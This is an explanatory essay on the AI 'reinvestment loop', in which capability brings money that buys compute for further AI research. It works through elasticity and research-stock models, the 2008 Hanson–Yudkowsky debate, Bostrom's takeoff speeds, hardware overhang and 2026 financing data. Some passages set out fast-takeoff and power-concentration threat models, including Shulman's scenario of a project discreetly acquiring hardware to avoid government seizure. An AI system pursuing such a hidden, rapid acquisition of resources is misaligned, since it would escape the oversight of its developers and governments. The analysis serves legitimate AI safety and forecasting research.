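# Could an AI developer turn money into a rapid jump in AI capability? Investment, compute and the reinvestment loop

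## What is the reinvestment loop?

The reinvestment loop is a cycle in which better artificial intelligence (AI) brings in money, the money buys computing power, and the computing power is used to improve the AI further. AI developers such as OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, already do this, with each cycle taking months or years. People who study catastrophic risk from AI worry about a much faster version, in which a company slightly ahead of its rivals completes several cycles within days and ends up with an AI far more capable than anyone else's. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were debating whether one project could gain such a lead in 2008.

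Suppose that on a Monday a developer finishes an AI that is better at research and programming than any other. The developer shows it to investors, who wire $20 billion by Tuesday night. On Wednesday the developer rents every spare AI chip it can find. It increases the number of instances working on its own research from one thousand to twenty thousand and runs each one twice as fast. By the weekend they have produced a better AI, and the following Monday the developer goes back to the investors with it. After a few more weeks like this, competitors might be unable to close the company's lead, which was originally a few months.

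Every sentence of that story hides an assumption, and some of the assumptions are much shakier than others.

### The basic terms

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI. It comes from specialised chips in data centres, and a gaming computer's graphics card provides a small amount of the same thing. Companies often state their compute in gigawatts, a measure of the electrical power their data centres can draw.

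Developers spend compute on training, which creates or improves a model, and on inference, which runs the finished model. Training is like a doctor's years at medical school, and inference is like the appointments with patients afterwards. The schooling is long and expensive. Each appointment costs little by comparison, but there can be many of them.

A copy is one running instance of a model, working on its own task. When two people ask ChatGPT for a recipe at the same moment, two copies answer. Serial speed is how fast a single copy runs. Adding copies doesn't raise it, just as hiring a second cook lets a restaurant serve more dinners but doesn't shorten the cooking time of a three-hour stew. Money can buy some serial speed as well as more copies. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) describes a "Fast mode" for the model GPT-5.6 Sol that runs at up to 2.5 times the standard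 speed for twice the price, with no change in intelligence.

### Five steps

The loop breaks into five steps, and each of them already happens to some degree.

1. Capability to money. A developer sells access to its AI, or persuades investors that it will soon have something better to sell. Revenue can move quickly: Anthropic's reached $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about two and a half times the $4.7 billion of the quarter before, according to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. But revenue is not the main source of funds. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that investors' expectations finance most of what the leading developers spend.

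2. Money to compute. The developer rents chips or buys them. The delivery time, meaning the gap between paying for compute and being able to use it, may be anything from very short to several years.

3. Compute to machine labour. The developer uses the chips for inference, running more copies of its AI or faster ones, and sets them to work on AI research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues cite as a sign of how fast this input is now growing.

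4. Machine labour to better AI. The copies write code, run experiments and look for better ways to train the next model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped to rewrite the software that serves its models to customers, which cut the cost of serving them by 20 percent. That made the AI cheaper to run, though not any smarter, so it is at best a partial example.

5. Better AI to more money. Customers or investors pay again, and pay more, because the new AI is better than the last one. Without this step the cycle stops after one turn.

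In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer describes something close to this loop as the company's business model (Friar, 2026). She calls it a "flywheel" in which compute powers research, research improves products, products bring in revenue, and "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation." She reports that OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion, so both roughly tripled each year. This growth is consistent with a working loop, but it is weak evidence about cause and effect. Compute and revenue would have grown in much the same way if investors had paid for more compute in the hope of future sales while demand for chatbots was booming anyway.

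The flywheel also leaves out what makes the reinvestment loop unusual, which is that an AI developer's extra capacity can itself do at least some of the research. Many businesses reinvest their revenue in capacity, but a railway that spends its fares on more track still needs people to design better trains. The hypothesis of a sudden jump depends on AI coming to do a large share of the research. Anthropic seems to be counting on this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing for its stock market listing, interprets "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, as the core of the business plan.

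### A loop and a one-off jump

Suppose the developer in the story raised its $20 billion, ran twenty thousand copies and got a better AI, but then could not raise more money or could not get more chips. It would have had a one-off jump, meaning a single increase in compute that does not repeat by itself. A developer can also get a one-off jump without raising any money if it moves chips from serving customers to research, but only until it has moved all of those chips.

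A one-off jump can still be large. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises Bostrom's suggestion that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. This would be easiest if there were a hardware overhang, meaning existing compute that a new AI could use at once but that earlier AI could not use well. In the discussion below the guide, one participant objects that such overhangs have probably been used up already "and are anyway one-off events". Another comment makes the related point that if hardware is cheap and helpful, it would be odd for a project to reach human-level AI without already using a lot of it.

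Recent figures support that objection. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, with $131 billion on hand. A company of that size might double its compute with a very good funding round, but it could not multiply it by a thousand, as a small group with a brilliant program and a few rented machines perhaps could.

A reinvestment loop sustains itself if each turn produces enough to pay for another at least as large. Economists express this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it.

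Take the simplest loop through money. Let *a* be the elasticity of the developer's budget to its AI's capability, and *b* the elasticity of capability to compute. Assume, as they do, that a budget one percent larger buys one percent more new compute each year. If *T* is the stock of compute the developer already has, capability is then proportional to *T* to the power *b*, and the new compute it adds each year is proportional to *T* to the power *ab*. Three things can happen:

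- If *ab* is below 1, growth slows down in percentage terms. With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.5, for example, the product is 0.4, and doubling the stock of compute raises annual purchases by only about 32 percent. The stock is then growing at about two thirds of its former rate.
- If *ab* is exactly 1, compute grows at a constant percentage rate.
- If *ab* is above 1, the growth rate itself keeps rising. With a product of 1.2, each doubling of the stock raises the growth rate by about 15 percent.

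The last of these cases is self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers. A loop can therefore be real and still fall short of an explosion. The example also ignores wear and tear on the chips and assumes constant elasticities, though these may change. A loop might meet the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration for a while and then fall below it, for instance if a chip shortage raises prices.

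### Two other routes

AI can also improve quickly through better software, without new investment or more chips. The AI finds more efficient algorithms, which make it more capable and so better at finding further ones. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as the "core feedback loop" and at first hold compute constant to isolate it.

Better software and bought hardware are often hard to tell apart from outside, because both show up as more machine labour. If the cost of serving a model falls by 20 percent, the same budget supports 25 percent more work, a gain the company could also get by buying more chips. *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research* estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of capability has fallen about tenfold a year since 2022, while the hardware used for inference has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Together these could support 25 times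 as many AI workers each year. If these estimates are roughly right, most of that growth comes from efficiency, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to money.

A developer can both buy hardware and improve its algorithms. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* offers a toy model in which an AI decides at each moment whether to earn money for hardware or improve its own algorithms. Intelligence in the model equals the logarithm of the product of software and hardware. Doubling either one therefore adds the same amount of intelligence, so it makes sense to pursue whichever doubling takes less time and money. In *New report*, Yudkowsky used a broader concept that covers both options, "returns on cognitive reinvestment", and counted extra computing power and faster computers among the possible investments.

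The other alternative is AI that speeds up chip production, by designing better chips or by helping to build and run the factories. This increases the total amount of compute in the world, whereas a developer that rents chips this week mostly changes who is using the existing ones. Over longer periods, renting can also increase supply, because heavy demand raises prices and high prices encourage manufacturers to expand, but a new factory can't be built within a week.

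Real companies mix all of these. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, describes OpenAI's software, models, products and hardware designed for its own workloads as a single system in which every layer strengthens the next. So evidence that AI progress is speeding up would not by itself be evidence for the reinvestment loop in particular.

### Why the speed matters

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6* describes how Bostrom classifies takeoffs by length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These categories are rough, and a takeoff of three weeks would fall between moderate and fast. The story of the developer and its investors is an attempt to describe how ordinary commercial means could produce a fast takeoff, or something close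 to one.

The length of the takeoff determines what anyone can do about mistakes. If progress is slow, a developer that finds a fault in its safety methods can correct it before the AI becomes much more powerful, a point made in the AI safety textbook from the French centre CeSIA. If an AI goes through several generations in a week, testers may still be working on a version the company has already replaced. A safety method that was good enough for the first generation might fail on the fourth, and no one would have had time to check.

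Governments and courts are slower than testers. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that accelerated progress would force the world to settle very large questions much faster than its institutions can handle, without room for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error." Bostrom writes of fast takeoffs that "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost," a line quoted in a reader's chapter notes on *Superintelligence* (2020). This fits the software route better than the reinvestment loop, because it is difficult to raise billions of dollars and rent a large part of the world's spare chips without the lenders and chip owners noticing, even if they don't understand what the chips are for.

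Speed could also concentrate power. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of a rival and starts to progress ten times as fast, while the rival continues at the ordinary pace. Three months later, the leader has added thirty months' worth of ordinary progress and the rival only three. A modest commercial advantage has grown into a gap of two and a half years, and whoever controls the leading AI might use it to get further ahead in business, politics or war. This conclusion depends heavily on the rival continuing at the ordinary pace, which rivals with money of their own are unlikely to do.

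### How much, and how long?

Whether this route could lead to a fast takeoff depends on how much each of the five steps multiplies what goes into it and how long each step takes. People who argue about the loop often consider only one of these. The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* dismisses a takeoff of days or hours as "simply absurd", arguing that scientific and engineering projects do not work over such short periods. This objection is about time, and it would stand even if the returns to research were enormous. It is weaker against an AI that thinks much faster than humans, because it draws on experience of projects that humans ran at human speed. Cunningham and colleagues' condition is about how much the loop multiplies its inputs. A loop could meet that condition and still take years to complete a cycle, and they expect the loops that run through the wider economy to be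 slower than the one that runs through software.

The strengths of the steps multiply, so one weak step weakens the whole loop, while their delays add up, so a lap takes at least as long as its slowest step. Suppose it takes two weeks to raise the money, a year to get the chips, a day to start the new copies and six weeks for them to produce a better AI, or about 422 days in all. Making the research ten times faster saves only 38 of those days, whereas getting the chips within a week would shorten the lap to about nine weeks. Developers avoid some of this delay by ordering chips long before they need them. But they then bought those chips on the basis of an earlier AI, and the chips give the new one a one-off jump when they arrive. The loop itself can run in days only if every step takes days or less.

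## Where did the argument come from, and what did its first critics say?

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument for a sudden jump in AI in 1965. He wrote that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument did not involve money or account for the cost of hardware and electricity. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) starts from Good's passage.

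In November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects them, along with guest posts by the researcher Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller. ("Foom" was their word for AI improving itself very quickly.) Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which spends millions on a set of tools that help to improve one another. It sells a few minor patents but keeps the main improvements to itself, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson brought investors into the argument by asking what would convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

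Hanson offered a real case for comparison, that of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart led a team that built computer tools partly to help it build better ones. In 1968 the team showed an audience of computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart foresaw the future of computing better than almost anyone, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that building tools takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the important difference was how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. A better mouse made Engelbart's engineers slightly more productive, but it didn't give him more engineers.

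### Hanson's story about emulations

The most important exchange for the reinvestment loop consists of three posts from 22 November 2008 and the comments under them. Hanson chose to write about whole-brain emulations, the case he thought he understood best, and none of the posts is about today's kind of AI. An emulation is software that imitates a scanned human brain closely enough to think and talk as the person would. It matters economically because it could do a skilled person's job, and its owner could run as many copies as the available computers allowed.

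Hanson expected investors to anticipate this. He reasoned that the exclusive right to make an emulation that cost less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars, so in principle a project with a 1 percent chance of success might be worth a trillion. But he doubted that any group able to direct a trillion dollars would believe the pitch, because too many clever people make wild claims. He expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1 percent chance cost less than a billion. His doubt that anyone would commit a trillion dollars looks less safe now that Anthropic's compute commitments are close to that sum, although the company's backers are paying for a product with customers rather than a 1 percent chance of success.

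Hanson expected most brain emulation projects to fail. He thought that when one succeeded, its closest competitor could hardly be much more than a year behind, because there aren't many ways to emulate a brain and news of a success would attract enormous investment. The leader would then try to make its emulation cheaper. Hanson expected it to find "several orders of magnitude" of savings easily, after which further savings would quickly become hard to find.

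Hanson then considered the reinvestment loop directly. He granted that once the leader started selling, the revenue might help it pull ahead. But it might take months or years for the leader to get regulatory approval and learn how to sell the product, and for customers to reorganise their work around it. Meanwhile information would leak, and the first project to reach a price that customers would pay might not be the first to reach a much lower one. He concluded that the leader might earn trillions and its home country might dominate the world about as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but that nobody would take over.

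### Where the hardware would come from

Shulman accepted most of this story but drew a different conclusion from one part of it. Hanson had the project start selling when an emulation became much cheaper than a human worker. Shulman pointed out that running another copy of one of the project's own engineers would then also be cheaper than hiring a person. The copy would already know the project, and if it lacked some knowledge, it could study at high speed and then be copied itself. Only the supply of hardware would then limit the research, not the supply of experts.

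Shulman suggested several ways to get the hardware. A government could give the project a large share of the country's server farms, enough for many millions of copies. If no government backed it, the project could earn money from music, computer games, books and other products that need no regulator's approval and no change in anyone's workplace. It would sell these online through an existing company without mentioning who had made them. Or it could approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who controlled server farms. To prove its claims, it could produce a long, original text on any subject immediately on request, which no human could do.

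These routes differ a lot in speed. The first reallocates existing compute without involving money, so it isn't part of the reinvestment loop. Online sales address Hanson's point about regulators and workplaces, but people buy a limited number of songs and games each week, and the project would have to build an audience. The billionaires could act within days if they believed the demonstration. Shulman's fastest private route therefore depends on persuading a few people, and it gives the project only the server time they control.

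Miller proposed renting hardware instead of buying it. Suppose a group has $300 million and needs a thousand hours of computing to prove that it has created an emulation. Miller estimated that by renting off-peak capacity, it could use roughly $3 billion worth of hardware for that long, ten times what it could buy. This implies that an hour's rent is about one ten-thousandth of the purchase price. At that rate, fourteen months of rent would equal the purchase price, so the tenfold increase is available only to a group that needs the hardware briefly.

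The increase also bought very little in Miller's example. He guessed that the first emulation would need ten seconds to think as much as a person does in one, so the thousand hours would yield a hundred hours of human thought, at $3 million an hour. That is enough for a demonstration but useless as research labour. Miller expected the demonstration to come years before emulations dominated the economy, and he expected governments to notice it and spend trillions on competing projects. People who argue for a sudden jump often find his renting trick useful, but he forecast a long and very public race.

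### Shulman's equation

Shulman also put his argument into a small model. Let *s* be the stock of research on emulation design, measured in researcher-years. Let *h* be the amount of hardware the project has, and let *e* be the number of emulated researchers it can run on one unit of that hardware. Better designs make the hardware go further, so *e* depends on *s*. The project then adds to its stock of research at the rate

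*ds/dt = h · e(s)*

For example, with 1,000 units of hardware and five researchers on each, the project does 5,000 researcher-years of work in a year. If that work raises *e* from five to six, the project does 6,000 the next year.

Shulman treated *h* as fixed in the short run. The time it takes to go from one level of research, *s₀*, to a higher one, *s₁*, is then

*t = (1/h) × ∫ ds/e(s)*, with the integral running from *s₀* to *s₁*.

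The integral has no *h* inside it, so ten times the hardware divides every interval by ten, whatever *e(s)* looks like. Whether the intervals get longer or shorter as research accumulates depends only on *e(s)*. The table shows how long three successive doublings of *s* would take if the first takes a year on the original hardware.

| How *e* grows with *s* | Three doublings with hardware *h* | Three doublings with 10*h* |
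|---|---|---|
| As the square root of *s* | 12, 17 and 24 months | 1.2, 1.7 and 2.4 months |
| In proportion to *s* | 12, 12 and 12 months | 1.2, 1.2 and 1.2 months |
| As *s* to the power 1.5 | 12, 8.5 and 6 months | 1.2, 0.85 and 0.6 months |

In the top row, progress slows down with either amount of hardware, but sooner with ten times as much. In the bottom row, it speeds up with either amount. Whether progress slows down or speeds up therefore depends on *e(s)*, while the amount of hardware affects only how quickly it happens.

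Shulman went somewhat further, writing that diminishing returns might outweigh the feedback when the hardware base is small, but that a large base would cause an intelligence explosion. The equation doesn't support that on its own, because a process that dies out on a small base also dies out on a large one. His claim makes more sense if the project's human researchers are counted too. Suppose 5,000 people work on the design alongside hardware for 50 copies. Doubling *e* adds another 50 copies, or about 1 percent of the total workforce, so the feedback is negligible. With hardware for 500,000 copies, doubling *e* nearly doubles the workforce. A large hardware purchase can therefore move a project from a regime where the feedback is negligible to one where it is strong.

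A takeoff that fit the three doublings in the top row into one week would require about 230 times the original hardware, on which they take about 53 months. That is a lot, but it isn't absurd for the kind of project Shulman was thinking of, which went from a research budget to a nation's server farms.

Hanson's expectation about savings also fits the model. If the first few orders of magnitude come easily and the rest are hard, *e(s)* rises steeply and then flattens, which would give a burst that runs out. Both men could accept that curve and still disagree about what a leader could do with the burst. Yudkowsky, though, objected to the steep part. He didn't see how anyone could make an emulated brain a thousand times more efficient without understanding how it works, and he thought that anyone who understood it that well could also make it smarter.

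The model holds *h* fixed, so it leaves out revenue, borrowing and delivery delays. It describes a one-off jump in hardware followed by a software loop, whereas a reinvestment loop would need *h* to grow with *s*. It also leaves out rivals and experiments, so the only hardware the research uses is what runs the researchers. Finally, it adds up researcher-years regardless of how long the work takes. A million copies working for half a minute count as one researcher-year, although they would hardly have time to read one another's notes.

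One reader of a later discussion, *Seq Rerun Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, objected to the fixed *h*. The reader argued that emulations would run on computing time that anyone can buy by the second at a fixed price, so a slow-changing stock of hardware is the wrong thing to model. That is roughly right for a small customer, but one who wants most of the world's spare chips can't expect the price to stay the same.

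### Is the leader's research really cheaper?

Hanson thought Shulman had made a "basic economic confusion". He argued that a company gets rich if it can sell a product for more than it costs to make, but being rich doesn't make it better than other rich companies at finding new ways to get richer, because anyone else with money can invest in research too.

Yudkowsky replied that this ignored the product's ability to do research. He argued that whoever has the cheapest emulations also gets the cheapest research into making emulations cheaper. Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost, which is the value of what someone gives up by using a resource one way rather than another.

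Suppose an emulated researcher costs $10 an hour to run, and customers would pay $90 an hour for one, just under the human wage of $100. By Hanson's reckoning, the leader's own research costs it $90 an hour, because it could have sold that hour to a customer. A rival would pay the same $90 to rent the copy. Yudkowsky answered that the leader still gets its researchers wholesale while others pay retail, and that this advantage would compound. Hanson replied that if buying from yourself were such a bargain, companies would form huge cooperatives and sell to one another at cost, but real conglomerates usually become more efficient when broken up.

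Hanson is right about the accounting, but his conclusion also requires that the leader can sell the copies at that price and that its rivals can buy them. The first condition is doubtful on his own account, in which customers take months or years to accept emulations. Many copies would have no buyers during that time, so the leader could put them to work on research and give up little beyond the $10 for the hardware. Slower acceptance would make this research cheaper.

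Shulman disputed the second. He argued that only the leader knows how to make a cost-effective emulation, so for a while it gets a far higher return on research spending than anyone else. If it sold the technology, it would soon lose control of it, because intellectual property is not secure, and competitors would drive down the price. Even a company that cared only about profit would do well to keep the design private and improve it for some time before selling it. Yudkowsky added that many software companies already keep their source code private and sell only the service. A company that did this could earn revenue while protecting its design, but its rivals could also rent its researchers unless it refused to serve them.

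So the disagreement about opportunity cost was largely about whether the leader would sell to everyone. Hanson's argument is strong if it does, but weak if the leader keeps its best researchers to itself.

### Lenders and governments

Miller raised a different problem for Shulman. The leading firm can do more with a dollar than a competitor with a worse design. But if investors expect the competitor to make a profit in the long run, it can raise all the money it wants on the capital markets, so the leader's revenue gives the leader no financial advantage.

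This is a good argument against the money part of the loop, but not against the technical part. Firm B can rent as many chips as firm A but still gets fewer researchers from each chip. In Shulman's notation, the two firms have the same *h* but different *e*.

Shulman answered that capital markets work this way only if lenders expect to get their money back. A firm borrowing to finance an intelligence explosion could promise absurdly high interest, but if the explosion succeeded, the firm would be so powerful that no court could make it pay. The lenders would have to trust it to keep its promise. Shulman raised this as an obstacle for firm B, but it applies to firm A as well. A lender who fully believes the story therefore has a reason not to lend to either firm. Perhaps the lender would insist on control instead, or would hope to share in the winnings of a friendly victor. Otherwise the money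 has to come from people who expect the firm to become valuable but not all-powerful.

He also thought lenders would worry about expropriation, because a government that understood what the firm was about to release would use national security laws to take the technology. He found it absurd to suppose that the firm could "proceed unmolested". This is why he spent so long on ways to pay for hardware without attracting attention, such as songs, games and discreet billionaires. Hanson found all this overwrought. He compared Shulman's comments to paranoid rants and argued that firms and nations would adopt emulations for the same reason they adopt any other cost-saving technology. He said that people who assume a total war behave as though they were in one, and that his opponents were assuming it. Miller replied that war is rare today mostly because it is unprofitable, and that this could change.

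Near the end of the argument, Yudkowsky remarked, "Any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." Hanson agreed and thought this supported his side. If most FOOMs would be slow, he said, anyone who expects a fast one needs to explain why it would be an exception.

### Returns on reinvestment

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky tried to set out what such an argument would have to establish. The report's central concept is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much more thinking an AI gets back from the thinking it puts into improving itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called *k*. The reaction grows if *k* is above one and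 dies away if it is below one.

In Fermi's reactor *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, from the further decay of the fission fragments. Without them *k* would have been 0.9946, too low to keep the reaction going, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived. Had *k* been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. Yudkowsky warned that he wasn't arguing by analogy, but the example shows that two processes can multiply by the same factor at very different speeds.

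He then described three possibilities for AI:

- With *k* well below one there is an "intelligence fizzle". Each further gain takes exponentially more computing power, and a million copies of a genius achieve only slightly more than one.
- With *k* slightly above one there is an "intelligence combustion". AI gradually speeds up the world economy, and no single AI contributes more than a sliver of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson hadn't confirmed it.
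- With a prompt *k* far above one there is an intelligence explosion, in which an AI can reinvest its gains on short timescales.

The third involves money. The AI might rewrite its own software, or it might buy or steal "orders of magnitude more hardware on clustered servers", and neither would require building a chip factory first. In the fission analogy, rented servers correspond to prompt neutrons and new factories to delayed ones. Yudkowsky expected these quick gains to run out, but not before the AI had become clever enough to design much better hardware by other means. He supported the high *k* mainly with evidence from human evolution, in which fairly small changes to the brain seem to have produced large gains in ability. He had no measurement of how much an AI could gain from ten times the servers, and he presented the subject as an open problem.

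### Bostrom's equation and hardware overhang

A year later Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gave the debate its best-known formula:

*Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom acknowledged that the equation is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure the three quantities. It is more useful as a checklist than for calculation.

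In Chapter 4 of the book, Bostrom discusses buying hardware at some length, mostly under recalcitrance. He argued that once the software is as capable as a person, a project can run more copies of it or move it to faster computers, and the only difficulty is getting the computers. How difficult that is depends on the timescale. In the short term, computing power should grow roughly in proportion to funding, and cloud services let the project avoid waiting for a delivery. A little later, the price rises as investors compete for the existing machines, until running an extra copy of the software costs about as much as it earns. Later still, manufacturers expand their factories and build new ones, which normally takes several years.

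He suggested that purchases "might easily add several orders of magnitude of computing power", but added in brackets that this depends on how frugal the project was beforehand. His examples show how much this matters. He wrote that a program that runs on a PC could be scaled up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, while one that already needs a supercomputer would be far more expensive to scale.

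The rising price is Hanson's opportunity cost applied to hardware. In a competitive market, the owners of the computers end up with most of the profit from running AI on them. Bostrom allowed for an exception when only one project has the software. No one else will then pay as much for the machines, so the project may be able to rent them cheaply. A project with a comfortable lead can therefore buy more compute per dollar than one in a close race.

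Hardware also contributes to optimization power. In the first phase of a takeoff, most of that power comes from outside the AI. Bostrom expected it to grow as the project's promise became clear, because people would work harder and the project would recruit more of them and buy more computing power. In the second phase, after what he called the crossover, most of the optimization power comes from the AI itself. Each gain in capability then increases optimization power proportionally, so growth is exponential if recalcitrance stays constant. He thought a fast takeoff could happen even if recalcitrance rose moderately, as long as optimization power rose quickly enough.

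Crossover is hard to reach. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 percent faster. If Google's staff spend half a percent of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05 percent of their time, so the next improvement arrives very slightly sooner. A company would have to produce most of what its own work depends on before this kind of feedback had much effect. An AI that does research is a far better candidate than a search engine, but the example illustrates how far a useful product can be from crossover.

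The whole discussion rests on the idea of a hardware overhang. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) explains how one could arise. Suppose computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for human-like intelligence prove extremely hard to find. When someone finally finds them, the world is full of cheap computers that can run them immediately, and AIs might soon outnumber people. *Superintelligence 27*, a guide to a later chapter of Bostrom's book, adds that faster progress in hardware makes for a larger overhang and therefore a faster intelligence explosion. The argument only works if the software arrives after the hardware, and fairly suddenly.

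### If hardware helps so much, why isn't it in use already?

Readers of Bostrom's book doubted that the software would arrive in this way. They objected that a project would already be using any hardware that was cheap and helpful, and they made the same point about what Bostrom called content. He imagined an AI that reaches roughly human level and only then reads the Library of Congress, within a few weeks. A participant in the discussion below *Superintelligence 6* asked how an AI could have learned to read so well without already having read most of the internet. This objection looks much stronger now, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the start.

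Another participant tried to defend the overhang argument by suggesting that an AI below some threshold might be unable to use the extra resources at all, while one above it could. But then, as the participant conceded, something has to explain the threshold, and the overhang no longer explains anything. A second suggestion was that a human-level AI could earn or steal money that the project didn't already have. The participant thought this might apply to a few people working in a basement, but not to a project with a government's budget.

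AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, developed the objection more systematically in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as people.) The group measures a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the previous rate of progress. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare. The group had verified around five when it wrote the page and knew of several other likely cases.

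AI Impacts examined an argument close to Shulman's, which it called "deployment scaling". Developing the first advanced AI takes enormous effort, but copying it takes almost none, so the world might go from one such AI to a huge number of them very quickly. AI Impacts replied that this is true of nearly all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers without dramatic effect, because those computers already had one that was only slightly worse. Copying can make an existing discontinuity larger, but it's hard to see how it could create one. If somebody produced human-level software when computers had nothing comparable, it would spread fast and change a great deal, but it would have been a discontinuity before anyone copied it.

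AI Impacts answered a related argument in the same way. The argument was that searching for a good AI design takes more computation than training one system, and training takes more than running it, so a developer that had enough computation for the search must be able to run vast numbers of copies at the end. The group replied that this may well be true, but that it was also true of the slightly worse system before it.

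This is a strong reply to anyone who infers a jump from copying alone, but a weaker one to anyone who expects a feedback loop, in which each step is only a little larger than the last and the steps come faster and faster. AI Impacts accepted that such a loop could look much like a discontinuity from outside. But it argued that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely go fast or far enough to dominate anything, so there must be some special reason to expect this one to be different. It said it would find the argument strong if quantitative models of the loop suggested very fast growth, and people have since built such models.

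Another weakness of the "already in use" objection is that it assumes a project will have bought all the hardware worth buying. But a project can buy only what its investors will pay for, and they may refuse until they have seen a demonstration. A successful demonstration could then bring in money for hardware that would have been useful all along. This is probably the best reply available in defence of the sudden-jump hypothesis, but it works only if investors are sceptical beforehand. Investors now pay for compute years in advance because they expect success, so much of the money that a demonstration could have brought in is already being spent.

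A large increase in funding may not speed up progress much. *Superintelligence 6* briefly looks at renewable energy, where rich countries' research funding rose steeply around the early 1980s after an oil crisis. The indicators of technical progress show surprisingly little relation to the funding, and some are almost straight lines. This is only one example, research can take many years to have an effect, and solar panels can't help with research as AI might. Still, it makes it harder to assume that a surge of investment will greatly speed up progress.

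### What each side had to assume

Hanson was willing to grant the leading project a head start of about a year, perhaps slightly more. On the original hardware in the table above, that is enough for one doubling of the stock of research. With ten times the hardware, the leader would finish all three doublings in less than six months, even in the row where progress slows down. Hanson therefore needed to assume that the leader couldn't get the hardware, that its improvements would leak within weeks, or that a few doublings of research wouldn't add much capability. He argued mainly for the second, saying that information leaks between human projects far more easily than it ever did between humans and chimpanzees, and that this had limited the gains of earlier innovators. Shulman replied that companies often keep technical secrets for at least a few months, which is long enough for his scenario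 once the hardware is in place.

Shulman's own assumptions are harder to satisfy together. The project has to stay hidden to avoid a government takeover, but it also has to get hold of a large part of the world's computers. A government running the project itself would face neither problem, and it wouldn't need revenue or investors. A private project would need backers rich enough to supply the hardware within days and willing to keep it secret.

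His argument also required the machine researchers to arrive all at once, and assuming they would be brain emulations made that more plausible. An emulation that is 90 percent finished may be useless, so a project might go from having no machine researchers to having as many as it could run. Language model developers, by contrast, put weaker models to work on their own research years ago and have been adding compute for them ever since, so the next model will replace copies that are already running, on chips that are already in use.

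## How quickly can a developer raise or earn the money?

The developer in the opening story raised $20 billion in two days. AI companies raised much larger sums in 2026, but their biggest deals took months. Money from sales arrives on a different schedule and has its own delays.

### From announcement to cash

On 27 February 2026, in *Scaling AI for everyone*, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. OpenAI didn't receive all the money that day, and the table shows when Amazon and SoftBank paid. It also includes an earlier SoftBank deal, which TechInformed describes, and Anthropic's share offering for comparison. The Amazon dates come from Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) and TMTPost's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, both based on Amazon's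 quarterly filings. The dates for SoftBank's part of the $110 billion come from its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026).

| Financing | Start | When the cash arrived |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank's first $30 billion for OpenAI | Commitment in March 2025 | $7.5 billion in April 2025, $22.5 billion on 26 December |
| Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI | Announcement on 27 February 2026 | $15 billion by the end of March, $13.7 billion in April to June, $21.3 billion in July |
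| SoftBank's second $30 billion for OpenAI | Signing on 27 February 2026 | $10 billion on 1 April and on 1 July, with the last $10 billion due on 1 October |
| Anthropic's share offering | Confidential filing, in the news by 1 June 2026 | About $118 billion on 20 November |

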